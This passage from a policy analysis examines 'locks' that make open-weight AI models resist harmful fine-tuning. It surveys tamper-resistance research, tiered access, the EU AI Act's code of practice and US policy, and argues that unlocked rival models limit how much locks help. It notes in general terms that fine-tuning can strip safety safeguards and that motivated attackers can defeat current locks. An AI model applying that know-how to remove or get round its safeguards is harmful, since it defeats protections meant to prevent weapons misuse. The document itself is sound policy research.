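Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas: curating data, training models to resist tampering, testing models by tampering with them, releasing models in stages, and tracing them after release. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

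Özcan and colleagues come closest to recommending a lock. They propose tiers of access in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay fully open. Vetted researchers could apply to download riskier ones, much as they now do for sensitive medical data, or work with them in an environment that hides the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier. They also call for research into built-in safeguards that would let developers open more capable models, including TAR, unlearning and Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's parameters so that only people with a key can modify it. Özcan and colleagues describe all of these safeguards as early-stage.

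A lock could in principle justify moving a model to a more open tier. The developer would first have to show that the lock held against the people the stricter tier was meant to exclude, and published locks have not met that standard.

### What the rules require

As of late 2026, the EU's rules come closest to requiring models to resist fine-tuning. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including when they publish the weights. It doesn't prescribe a lock or any other particular defence. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. The code calls for safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and that take account of how the company releases the model.

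A developer could try to meet this standard by filtering data or releasing the model in stages. Özcan and colleagues note that the code also encourages developers of open-weight models to document them and warn later users about risks, because monitoring is difficult after release. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

The AI Act exempts some less risky open-source models from certain documentation duties if the licence allows people to modify them and the weights are public. A developer could release a locked model under such a licence, so that users may legally make changes that the lock makes impractical. The model might qualify because the exemption refers to the licence, but exempting it would fit poorly with the reason for favouring open models.

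US federal policy has relied more on voluntary measures. Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models in mid-2025, and The Batch's *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place, AI Saves Whales* describes a later White House order as guidance for companies that build frontier models. The government has considered stricter options, including a system that would determine who may run or fine-tune certain models. That option appears in *Policy Approaches*, from the 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency. Henderson and Lemley write that California's AI Transparency Act relies partly on licences, because it requires some terms on responsible use to accompany models.

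### The problem of unlocked alternatives

The main policy objection to locking is that both attackers and ordinary users can choose another model. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best private ones by some months. A US or European rule would not make developers elsewhere lock their models, and people anywhere could download those unlocked models.

Companies also judge the same risks differently. Özcan and colleagues contrast two cases from 2025. Anthropic warned that its private model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on overall benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk directly, but the example shows that one company's caution may achieve little.

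A lock can delay misuse only until an equally capable unlocked model is available. If a rival publishes one six months after the locked model's release, the lock delays misuse by at most six months, and by only one month if someone shares an unlocked copy of the locked model after a month. The EU's code of practice applies similar reasoning to theft, exempting a company from the duty to secure its model if a more capable one is already available to download.

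Supporters can correctly reply that locks matter most at the frontier, where no unlocked model is as good. But attackers also have the strongest reason to break the locks on frontier models, and existing designs are weakest against highly motivated attackers.

Supporters of locks can also reply that locks prevent casual misuse, since a firm that weakens a model's refusals by accident isn't looking for an unsafe model. This argument is much stronger for selective defences than for general locks, because a selective defence lets the firm train the model and so gives it no reason to switch. If a general lock stops the firm from training on its customer records, it will probably switch to an unlocked model and may weaken that one's refusals instead. A general lock therefore protects only people who would give up on fine-tuning altogether.

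Competition also discourages developers from adopting general locks voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some companies publish weights so that others will build on them and buy more of the companies' other products. A lock makes a model less attractive to people who want to build on it. Locking is easier to justify commercially when the company sells access to fine-tuning or would otherwise keep the weights private.

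A company in that last position might use a lock to justify publishing a model it would otherwise consider too dangerous. If the lock then failed, the company would have released the dangerous model anyway, only later. Until a lock has withstood serious attempts to remove it, a developer should treat the model as unlocked when deciding whether to publish it.
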